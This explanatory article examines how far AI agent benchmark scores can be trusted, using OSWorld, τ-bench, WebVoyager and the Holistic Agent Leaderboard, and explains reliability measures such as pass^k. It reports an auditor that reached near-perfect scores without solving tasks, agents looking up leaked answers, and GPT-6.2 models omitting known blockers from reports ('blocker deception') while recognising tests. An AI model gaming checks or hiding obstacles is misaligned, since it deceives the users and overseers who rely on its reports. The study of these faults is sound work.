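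OSWorld has the fullest record. In January 2025, OpenAI's Operator scored 32.6% with 50 steps. That July, the test's creators repaired some faulty tasks and renamed it OSWorld-Verified. On its *OSWorld* page, XLANG Lab asks developers to compare new scores with results from OSWorld-Verified, and lets them leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. An agent from the software company UiPath, using GPT-5, scored 53.6% in September 2025. A month later, OSAgent, from the start-up TheAGI Company, scored 76.3%, the earliest result in Steel.dev's list to pass the students' 72.36%.

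The leading general-purpose models followed in 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% according to *OSWORLD 2.0*, and Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max led the list in October with 86.1%.

Some of the rise comes from changes in how agents were tested. Many of the recent agents could take 100 steps instead of 15, and they worked on repaired tasks. But more steps and a better prompt together added only about seven points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in 2024, so most of the improvement since then probably comes from the models and their training.

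### Which readings of the 2024 results were wrong

The results gave people good reason then not to leave an agent alone with even a two-minute computer task, but they were much weaker evidence about how long that would remain true. Xie and colleagues suggested that people and language models might complete tasks in quite different ways, because people's scores were much more even than the agents'. They may have been right, but agents built on language models still outscored the students about 18 months later. Anthropic made the better forecast in October 2024, when it expected computer use to improve rapidly.

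In April 2024, agents that used only screenshots did much worse than those given a text description of the screen. Xie and colleagues still expected screenshots to be the better input in the long run, because they work with any program. By October, Anthropic's system had closed the gap using screenshots alone. Page structure still helps some models on cluttered pages, but it is no longer essential.

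The 15-step limit was also misleading. Xie and colleagues considered it enough for most tasks, and AssistantBench runs longer than 15 actions almost always failed, so long runs looked like a sign that an agent was lost. Newer agents can use many more steps productively because they are better at noticing and recovering from mistakes.

The most lasting error was to treat the human baseline as the final goal. The students' score of 72.36% measured how well newcomers handled short tasks, most of them in a single program. Claude Opus 4.8 beat that score by 11 points but finished only about a fifth of the much longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

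## Can the published scores be trusted?

Published scores are accurate enough to show that agents improved greatly between 2024 and 2026. They are much less useful for choosing between two agents with similar scores, because researchers who checked popular benchmarks have found errors that raised or lowered agents' scores by 10 points or more.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a meaningful score. The first, outcome validity, is that an agent passes the check only if it completed the task. The second, task validity, is that an agent can complete the task only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they examined, seven violated the first condition and seven violated the second.

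### Wrong answer keys and outdated tasks

Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, the simulated customer-service desk, 24 have known problems, according to Princeton University's web page *τ-bench (airline, original)*. These include wrong answer keys, contradictions with the airline's policy and ambiguous descriptions. Princeton now also offers a version with only the other 26 tasks.

A wrong answer key usually understates an agent's ability, because the agent fails even when it handles the request correctly. But agents must be passing some of the faulty tasks, since the best average on Princeton's page is 58.8% and only 52% of the tasks are sound. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's earlier 20-point gain with the "think" tool and a better prompt may well reflect a real improvement, but because of the faults, neither its old score nor its new one is a good estimate of how many airline requests the model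 could handle.

OSWorld needed even more repairs. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months working through more than 300 reported problems, although the team had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before release. One task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent could reasonably change the blank line between them or leave it alone, but the answer key didn't allow for both. Other tasks depended on live websites that had since changed. For example, airlines redesigned their search pages, and the car-rental company Budget added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs.

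Most of these faults lowered agents' scores. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks they checked, which lowered the UI-TARS agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 points. Its overall score would have fallen much less, since 13 tasks are only 3.5% of the full benchmark.

XLANG Lab reported that some groups had modified tasks to get higher scores, while others ran their own versions, so their results were no longer comparable. Before adding an agent to its verified list, the lab now either runs the agent itself or checks the records of institutions it trusts.

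The repairs didn't remove every fault. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, judged that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors. The three leading scores are within three points of each other, so they don't show which agent is best. Epoch AI also found that an agent can do about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone, and replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of skill with a mouse and screen than it appears.

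### Passing without doing the work

An agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. In that 38%, the customer asks for something the airline doesn't allow, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty message also leaves the database unchanged, so the grader counts it as a success. Zhu and colleagues point out that the agent that does nothing beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

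This fault inflates the score of any agent that gives up easily, so an airline score of 40% could come from an agent that handles many requests well or from one that handles almost none. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of simple baselines next to the agents' scores, which would make the problem obvious.

They found smaller errors in WebArena, where lenient grading inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. The problem was more serious in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. Its designers hadn't properly separated the agent from the tests that graded it, so an agent could score 100% without finishing any of the jobs.

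In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor that reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. Within three rounds of repairs, the system also found ways to fix the weaknesses it had identified in WebArena and OSWorld. The audit shows how far an agent could inflate its score if it looked for such weaknesses, but it doesn't imply that agents earned the published scores this way.

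### Easy tasks on a few websites

By early 2025, the developers of Operator and Browser-Use had both reported success rates of nearly 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. But many of the tasks require little browsing. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple program that ran a Google search, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without using the website any further. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks.

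The grading was also unreliable. WebVoyager's judge is a language model that reads the agent's closing message, which may describe things the agent never did. When GPT-4o was the judge, its verdicts agreed with people's only 74% of the time.

Xue and colleagues then built a harder test called Online-Mind2Web. They sampled 650 tasks from an older collection, Mind2Web, but 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. They kept or rewrote usable tasks and added new ones to reach 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people judged every run, and a third settled disagreements.

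Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28% and 31%. They included Browser-Use, at 30.0%, and SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, at 30.7%. Most of the agents therefore showed no clear improvement over SeeAct, despite a year of apparent progress.

The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the gap between their scores doesn't exactly measure the error in the earlier ones. Part of the gap exists because the new tasks are harder, since the simple search program solved only 22% of a sample of them. The researchers told agents not to use Google Search, which may have lowered their scores, and left out websites with strong protection against bots, which probably raised them. On tasks that took a person five steps or fewer, Operator completed 83.1% and the Claude 3.7 agent 90.4%, so a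 score near 90% was realistic for short tasks but not for browsing in general.

Operator's most common mistakes were filtering and sorting errors, which caused 57.7% of its failures. These errors often happened because it overlooked a limit on a number or date. An agent with this weakness could easily miss a $220 cap on hotel rooms when booking travel. All six agents are now out of date, so these scores are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

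### Hidden costs and rehearsed tasks

A high score may also reflect how much a developer spent. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared three elaborate programming agents with very simple strategies on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The elaborate agents reviewed their mistakes or explored several solutions. One simple strategy called GPT-4 again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests, with slightly more randomness each time.

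The best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than this strategy, and one of the three, LATS, cost over 50 times as much. The elaborate agents' scores were real, but their designs contributed less to those scores than it appeared. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that reflection may still help with harder programming problems.

Developers can also build an agent around the tasks in a benchmark. In mid-2024 the leading agent on WebArena was STeP, which scored 35.8%. It contained ready-made procedures for particular tasks, such as opening a user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the website's address. This suited its developers, who wanted to automate tasks they knew in advance. But the score would mislead anyone choosing an agent for unfamiliar websites, or even for the same website after a redesign.

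The usual protection is a held-out test, a set of tasks that developers can't see while they build the agent. Of the 17 agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, only five had a suitable held-out test or planned to add one.

They also say that benchmarks understate agents because most tests don't let a person correct the agent partway through, although users do this all the time. In one experiment they cite, simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on difficult programming problems from 0% to over 86%. An agent that scores low when working alone can therefore still be very useful as an assistant.

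### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Princeton group then tested agents under common conditions. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper, from October 2025, reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, costing about $40,000 in total. The tasks cover web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. The researchers varied the model and the harness separately where they could and recorded the cost of each run. They also used a language model to search the logs for behaviour that a score wouldn't reveal, and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

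On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper agent was more accurate than the most expensive one. On Online-Mind2Web, two combinations of model and harness differed in accuracy by only two percentage points, though one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

More reasoning failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The "high" setting for Claude models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which weakens this as evidence against reasoning. Chance also affects scores when a benchmark has few tasks. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard lists a single run of 50 tasks for each agent, so the 95% confidence interval for a score of 50% is about 14 points either way. The top 13 entries all score between 44% and 56%.

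The logs showed that some errors raised scores and others lowered them. In eight AssistantBench runs, agents found the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the research. About 40% of the failed runs on three benchmarks involved an obstacle in the test setup, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. AssistantBench also instructed agents not to guess, which led some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, to withhold correct answers when their confidence was low.

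Leaked answers remain a problem. *Glasseek* (2026), a paper on agents that do research on the web, distinguishes answers an agent finds online during a test from those a model memorised in training. Its harness blocks searches and pages connected with known benchmarks. This can stop an agent from looking up answers, but it doesn't affect those the model has memorised.

The Princeton researchers found the most damaging leak in one of their own entries. They had tested a "few-shot" agent from τ-bench's official software. This type of agent gives the model worked examples before it starts, and the logs showed that some of these examples were tasks from the test itself. The researchers excluded the agent from the paper's analysis and removed its results from the leaderboard in December 2025.

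The leak affected some scores more than others. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) compares the few-shot agent with another agent, Tool-Calling, on 41 of the airline tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 51% with the leaked examples and 29% with Tool-Calling, while DeepSeek V3 scored 22% and 38%. The agents also differed in other ways, so subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't correct the leaked scores.

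### Errors in the software around the test

The choice of harness can also change what a result seems to show about a model. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games at six levels of reasoning effort. The model's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning between moves. Someone who saw only the standard harness's results would conclude that reasoning effort was crucial, even though it made little difference with the other harness.

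The gap remains with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Comparing one company's adapted score with another's standard score would therefore be unfair.

Liu found faults even in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's grading and cost records by recalculating results from its published files. A general-purpose agent appeared to trail Tool-Calling by 13 points on τ-bench's 41 airline tasks. τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, but the general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending. Only 51% of its runs reached the grader, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures.

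When Liu graded the ungraded runs, the agent's average rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged, so the corrected score still rewards doing nothing. But the score also rose, from 28% to 33%, on tasks that required a change to the database. In 23 of the ungraded runs, the agent had made the right change and received no credit.

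The leaderboard also overstated many costs. In 70 of the 134 runs Liu checked, the software had counted the model's usage twice. One run with Claude Opus 4.1 cost $74.99 but was listed at $149.98. This error can't fully explain the ninefold cost difference on Online-Mind2Web, since halving the higher figure would still leave a gap of more than four to one. Smaller cost differences on the leaderboard may not be real.

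The Princeton team confirmed the faults and added warnings in October 2026, but the old numbers were still up in early November. Liu found similar problems in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A legitimate correction to its grading code moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. When the software regraded four old files, it misread them, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points without any error message.

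### What to check before believing a score

- **The task.** Look for known faults, and find out what an agent that does nothing would score.
- **The grading.** Check whether the score counts finished tasks or partial credit, who or what judged the results, and how many runs the grader actually processed.
- **Access to the answers.** Find out whether the developers could see the test tasks and whether the agent could find the answers online.
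- **The conditions.** Compare agents only if they used the same version of the benchmark, the same step limit and comparable harnesses.
- **The cost.** Look for the price per task and the number of attempts allowed.
- **The margin.** With 50 tasks, ignore a lead of a few points unless repeated runs confirm it.

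## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed every time?

Agents often complete a task on one attempt and fail the same task on the next. An average score doesn't show this. Suppose a travel company tests two booking agents on 100 requests, eight times each, and both succeed in 60% of their runs. The steady agent completes the same 60 requests every time and never completes the other 40, while the erratic agent has a 60% chance on every request. The company could give the steady agent the kinds of request it handles well and leave the rest to staff, but it would have to check every booking the erratic agent made.

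Two measures tell these agents apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. For $T$ tasks, where the agent's chance of success on task $i$ is $p_i$ and the attempts are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i^k$$

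The steady agent's pass@8 and pass^8 are both 60%. The erratic agent's pass@8 is $1-0.4^8$, or about 99.9%, but its pass^8 is $0.6^8$, or about 1.7%.

Pass@k suits work where someone can throw away the failed attempts. A programmer can have an agent write eight versions of a function, test each and keep one that passes. This doesn't work for Maya and Thomas's trip to Lisbon, because each attempt could buy another set of tickets. If their employer books such trips every month, it needs to know pass^k.

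Researchers can't observe $p_i$ directly, so they run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c_i$. Raising the observed rate $c_i/n$ to the power $k$ would give too high a figure on average. A better method is to imagine drawing $k$ of the $n$ runs at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible draws, and $\binom{c_i}{k}$ of them contain only successes, which gives these estimates:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

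For a task with six successes in ten runs, pass^2 is 15/45, or 33.3%, whereas squaring the 60% success rate would give 36%. When $k$ equals the number of runs, $n$, a task counts towards pass^k only if every run succeeded.

### τ-bench

Programmers already used pass@k when *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for agents that deal with customers. The benchmark simulates two customer-service desks. In the 115 retail tasks, the agent cancels or changes orders and handles returns and exchanges. In the 50 airline tasks, it books, changes and cancels flights between 20 American cities.

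GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The instructions add that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent has to find out what she wants through conversation, look up her order and follow the shop's written policy.

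The policies contain rules that an agent couldn't guess. The shop allows only one exchange per order, so the agent must collect all the items before it starts. The airline's baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin. The software enforces some of these rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply others itself, such as by working out how many bags to charge for.

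When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also looks for required information in the agent's messages. For Mei Davis, the only change must be the return of the water bottle, and the agent must have told her both "54.04" and "41.64". The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where each factor is 1 or 0. The customer can phrase things differently each time without changing the correct outcome, so researchers can run the same task repeatedly. The check isn't complete, though. An agent that returned the bottle without asking for confirmation would break the policy and still pass.

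GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models, completing 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks, an average of 48.2%. Its chance of completing the same retail task eight times in a row (pass^8), averaged across tasks, was below 25%. If it had a 61.2% chance of success on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks far more reliably than others.

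Yao and colleagues read 36 of GPT-4o's failed retail runs. In 55% of them, the agent gave the customer wrong or incomplete information or put the wrong details into a request, such as choosing the wrong lamp from a long list. In 25%, it made a decision that broke the rules. One customer wanted to exchange several items, and the agent used up the only permitted exchange on one of them. In another 19%, it dealt with only part of the request, such as correcting the address on one order when the customer had asked it to correct the address on all their orders.

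The researchers also tested GPT-4o without the written policy in the prompt. Its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so common sense was enough for most of the requests it could handle. Its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The retail results are better evidence about consistency because about half of the airline tasks have known faults.

Other researchers have since extended the design. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which adds telecoms support tasks where the customer can use tools too. This is closer to real technical support, where an agent may have to guide someone through changing a setting on their own phone. *T1-Bench* (2026) also pairs a simulated customer with an agent that must follow policies, and includes requests that span several kinds of service.

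### Twenty attempts at the same job

The best recent evidence on repeated runs comes from Thinkingbox, a benchmark from Microsoft and four universities. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 507 tasks, with 20 runs of each task. The tasks cover online shopping, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. In a typical travel task, a customer wants to change a booking, and the agent has to check the reservation, the available rooms and a policy of nearly 3,700 words before changing anything.

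The customer's opening message is always the same, but it leaves out facts that the agent can learn only by asking. Programs check the final records for missing, wrong or extra changes, and a run passes only if it meets every condition. An agent that refunds the right order but also alters another customer's record fails.

| Model | Average success | Succeeded all 20 times | Share of successful runs on tasks it never failed |
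|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. Claude Opus 5 is fairly close to the steady agent, since most of its successes came on tasks it completed every time. Kimi-K3 was nine points behind it on average, but 30 points behind when all 20 attempts had to succeed. Qwen3.8-27B is more like the erratic agent, since it completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

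These results are much better than GPT-4o's on τ-bench in one respect, because succeeding 20 times in a row is much harder than succeeding eight times. The tasks differ, so comparing the scores gives only a rough measure of progress. Even 20 successes out of 20 doesn't prove that an agent is safe to leave alone with a task, because an agent with a 14% chance of failing each attempt would still pass all 20 about 5% of the time. The simulated customers also cooperate and keep the same goal throughout, whereas real customers change their minds.

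### When the tools fail

Real tools sometimes time out or reject requests when overloaded. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that can cause such errors on purpose and check whether the agent recovers. Its 300 tasks range from scheduling and company finances to analysing videos and advising clients. The researchers gave 14 models three attempts at each task.

Without added errors, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3, 70.4%, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher average score. An attempt passed if it scored above 0.75 out of 1, a more lenient standard than Thinkingbox's. When Ye and colleagues added errors, pass@3 stayed fairly stable, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 percentage points.

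Part of this difference is arithmetic. Suppose errors reduce an agent's chance of success from 95% to 85% on every task. Its pass@3 would fall only from 99.99% to 99.7%, but its pass^3 would fall from 86% to 61%. A 24-point fall in pass^3 can therefore come from a 10-point fall in the success rate on single attempts. A developer who looked only at the best of three attempts would miss a problem that customers would encounter regularly.

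An average score can also look steady while individual tasks flip between success and failure, because new failures on some tasks can cancel out new successes on others. On Claw-Eval's general office tasks, the typical standard deviation between rounds of attempts was only 1.2 percentage points.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Getting the same result each time is only one part of being reliable. A booking agent might pass every test and then fail when an airline changes its date format. Another might make few mistakes but never warn anyone about them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) adapt the approach engineers use to assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. They propose 12 measurements for agents, in four groups.

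| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way in identical conditions? | Outcomes, choice and order of actions, and use of time and money |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Success after tool failures, changes to the environment and rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success, and whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
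| Safety | How bad are its mistakes? | How often it breaks a rule, and how much harm results |

For consistency of outcomes, they take the success rate $\hat{p}_i$ on each task and calculate

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_i-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. The steady agent would therefore score 1 and the erratic one 0.04, although both complete 60% of the requests on average.

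The researchers measure robustness by dividing the agent's accuracy in altered conditions by its normal accuracy. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% when tools time out scores 0.75. They measure predictability with the Brier score, which compares the agent's stated confidence with the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. They square the difference for each task, average the squares, and subtract that average from 1.

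If an agent is 90% confident that it has booked the Lisbon hotel but is wrong, that task contributes a penalty of 0.81. At 30% confidence, the penalty would be 0.09, and Maya would also know to check the booking.

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into one score but keep safety separate, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still get an excellent average.

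Researchers tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Models from different companies had similar overall reliability. The researchers say consistency and predictability most need work.

$C_{\text{out}}$ can fall when an agent gets better. If a new model completes 60% of attempts at a task that the old one always failed, consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04, although most users would prefer the new model. Some of the slow progress may therefore reflect models starting to attempt harder tasks with partial success. The study also came out before GPT-6 Astra. Still, it fits the Thinkingbox results, in which a fairly small difference in average success went with a large difference in consistency.

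### Do agents report their own failures?

An unreliable agent would be less of a problem if it flagged its failures. Suppose a travel company's agent fails on 10 of 100 bookings and flags eight of the failures. Staff can fix those eight, leaving two for customers to discover. If the agent flags none, the company has to check all 100 bookings or let customers discover all 10 failures.

The software often gives no warning either. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs on Thinkingbox ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. The changes were wrong or incomplete, but they produced no error message for the harness to catch.

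In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which look for behaviour that users or developers wouldn't want. But in two tests, the GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The company added instructions to Codex, its programming agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

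A booking agent with this fault might be unable to open the document listing the dimensions of Maya's wheelchair, reserve the flight anyway, and report only that it had booked two seats. The message would be true, but Maya would have no reason to call the airline before she reached the airport.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the system card's summary, which refers to "known obstacles". The models had already encountered the problem and left it out of the report, so better error detection wouldn't fix this. The instructions in Codex suggest that how developers ask for a report makes a real difference. However, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time. It would therefore be risky to assume that the models report obstacles equally well in ordinary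 use.

Having another model review the work catches only some problems. On Claw-Eval, Ye and colleagues combined fixed checks with records from the services. An ordinary language-model judge missed 44% of the safety violations this method found, and 13% of the failures to recover from errors.

### Why the same request leads to different results

A language model assigns a score $z_j$ to each possible next token, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

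$$P(j) = \frac{e^{z_j/\theta}}{\sum_m e^{z_m/\theta}}$$

The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature, $\theta$, controls how much the choice varies. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the token with the highest score.

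Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical runs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can slightly change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server may group its calculations differently from one moment to the next. If two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one scores higher.

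The customer's wording also varies between runs. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so the agent faced differently worded versions of the same request. On a live website, prices, pop-ups and loading times also change. A small difference at the start can change what the agent does later, because every step depends on what is already in the context.

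Lowering the temperature removes some of this variation, but it can also make an agent make the same mistake every time, such as choosing the wrong hotel. More reasoning can help, though how much depends on the model. On Claw-Eval's general tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 rose by 23.6 points when Ye and colleagues increased its reasoning budget from low to high, while GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7.

Developers can also take some decisions away from the model. For example, if an airline's software rejects any hotel or fare above the company's limit, the agent can't overspend in any run. This works for rules that a program can check, but not for judgements such as which hotel Maya and Thomas would prefer.

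### Correcting an agent at the right moment

Some failures happen after the agent has done the hard part of the task. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a working server program, tested it successfully and stopped. The server shut down when the agent's command-line session ended, so the grader found nothing running.

Agarwal and Jain wrote rules for the harness to catch such failures without retraining the model. Each rule first checks whether it applies to the task, for example because the task requires a server that must stay available. It then monitors the agent's actions for a risky situation. If the agent tries to stop without separating the server from its own session, the harness prompts it to restart the server properly and test it again with a later command. In one run the agent did so and passed all seven of the grader's tests. Two other rules block risky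 actions, such as opening a damaged database before making a copy.

The researchers tested the rules on 87 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, using three versions of GPT-5.6 and two attempts per task. Without the rules, each version passed 16 to 19 of the tasks on only one of the two attempts.

| Model | Passed both attempts without rules | Passed both attempts with rules |
|---|---|---|
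| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.6% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.2% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.4% | 73.6% |

Sol's pass@2 changed by only 1.2 points, so the rules mostly helped it repeat its successes on tasks it could already solve. The gains are only three, five and eight tasks.

Agarwal and Jain tested whether an agent improves simply because something interrupts it and makes it look again. They ran Terra on the 14 tasks that its rules applied to, with five set-ups. Terra passed 61% of its attempts with the real rules and 39% with none. It passed 36% when the harness interrupted at the same moments but gave only general advice to review the work, 39% when told to verify its result every time, and 43% when asked to reconsider its solution. It took the intended corrective step in 22 of 24 attempts with the real rules, and in no more than 14 of 24 with any other set-up. It seems that specific instructions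 helped and general self-checking didn't.

The evidence is promising but thin. The main comparison showed a gain of 25 points for the real rules over the general advice, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 46. The p-value was 0.061, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if the wording of the rules had no effect. Both researchers work at Failproof AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that added rules make agents dependable. They also developed the rules by studying failures on the same benchmark, so the results don't show how well the rules would work on new tasks.

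A travel company could still use the method. If its booking agent sometimes reported success while a payment was pending, the company could add a rule that stops the agent from finishing until it has looked up the reservation in the airline's system. But someone would have to notice the failure first, and a rule about pending payments wouldn't catch other errors, such as a missing wheelchair request.

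## Why does success fall as tasks grow longer?

A single oversight is enough to lose Maya's wheelchair request, and a long task gives an agent more chances to make one. The simplest model of this treats a task as a chain of $n$ steps. The agent gets each step right with the same chance $p$, the steps don't affect each other, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

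Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake fails the task. Tasks in the original OSWorld took agents about 30 steps, so this agent would complete $0.99^{30}$, or 74%, of them. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 took one leading agent 318 steps on average, and at that length the success rate would fall to $0.99^{318}$, or 4%. To complete half of them, an agent would have to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

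Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent catches and repairs a share $r$ of them, only the rest do any damage:

$$P(\text{success}) = \left[1-(1-p)(1-r)\right]^n$$

With 99% of steps right, this gives:

| Steps | No repair | Half of mistakes repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 86% | 97% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 318 | 4% | 20% | 73% |

In this model, catching nine mistakes in ten is worth exactly as much as making a tenth as many.

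### One mistake leads to another

Real mistakes aren't independent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and biological data analysis. They call the command-line tasks "computer use", but the agents typed into a terminal and didn't operate a screen. People marked the first mistake in each run, and the researchers also had a label for every step of the software engineering and command-line runs.

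In software engineering tasks, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In command-line tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this increase probably comes from combining easy and hard tasks in the data, since agents make many wrong steps on a hard task whether or not one error causes the next.

When mistakes cluster, a flawless run is more likely, because the same number of mistakes falls into fewer runs. At the command-line rates, about 11% of steps would be wrong over many steps. These runs averaged 33 steps. If mistakes were independent, an agent would complete a run of that length without a mistake 2% of the time. With clustering, it would do so about 16% of the time.

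Once an agent makes a mistake, though, it is less likely to succeed than the simple model suggests. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs with a mistake, and in 38.5% of those runs they never noticed the first one. Recovery depended on the kind of work. Software engineering agents still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the mistake. Command-line agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but solved the task only 19% of the time. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in about one run in seven.

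Steps also differ in how much they matter. A booking agent that mistypes a city in a search loses a few seconds, but if it wrongly assumes that Maya and Thomas are coming back on 15 March, every later choice of flight and hotel will be wrong. Rahman and colleagues had two language models sort 6,967 mistakes into fresh errors and consequences of earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were the most common kind, but only 35% of them were fresh errors, compared with 69% of reasoning errors. The models agreed only moderately well, so these shares are approximate. About 43% of the failed runs had no decisive first mistake and went wrong gradually.

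*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested the $p^n$ formula directly. It gave ten open models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more.

The researchers conclude that success falls faster than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. The researchers treated tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long, so they predicted a success rate of $0.758^4$, or 33%, but the model completed 22.2%. DeepSeek V3, a stronger model, beat the prediction from the same calculation, completing 84.8% of the longer tasks instead of 74%. The factor of four is also questionable, because the longer tasks take a person at least six times as long as the shortest ones. A factor of six would put the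 prediction for Qwen3 30B at 19%, slightly below its real score.

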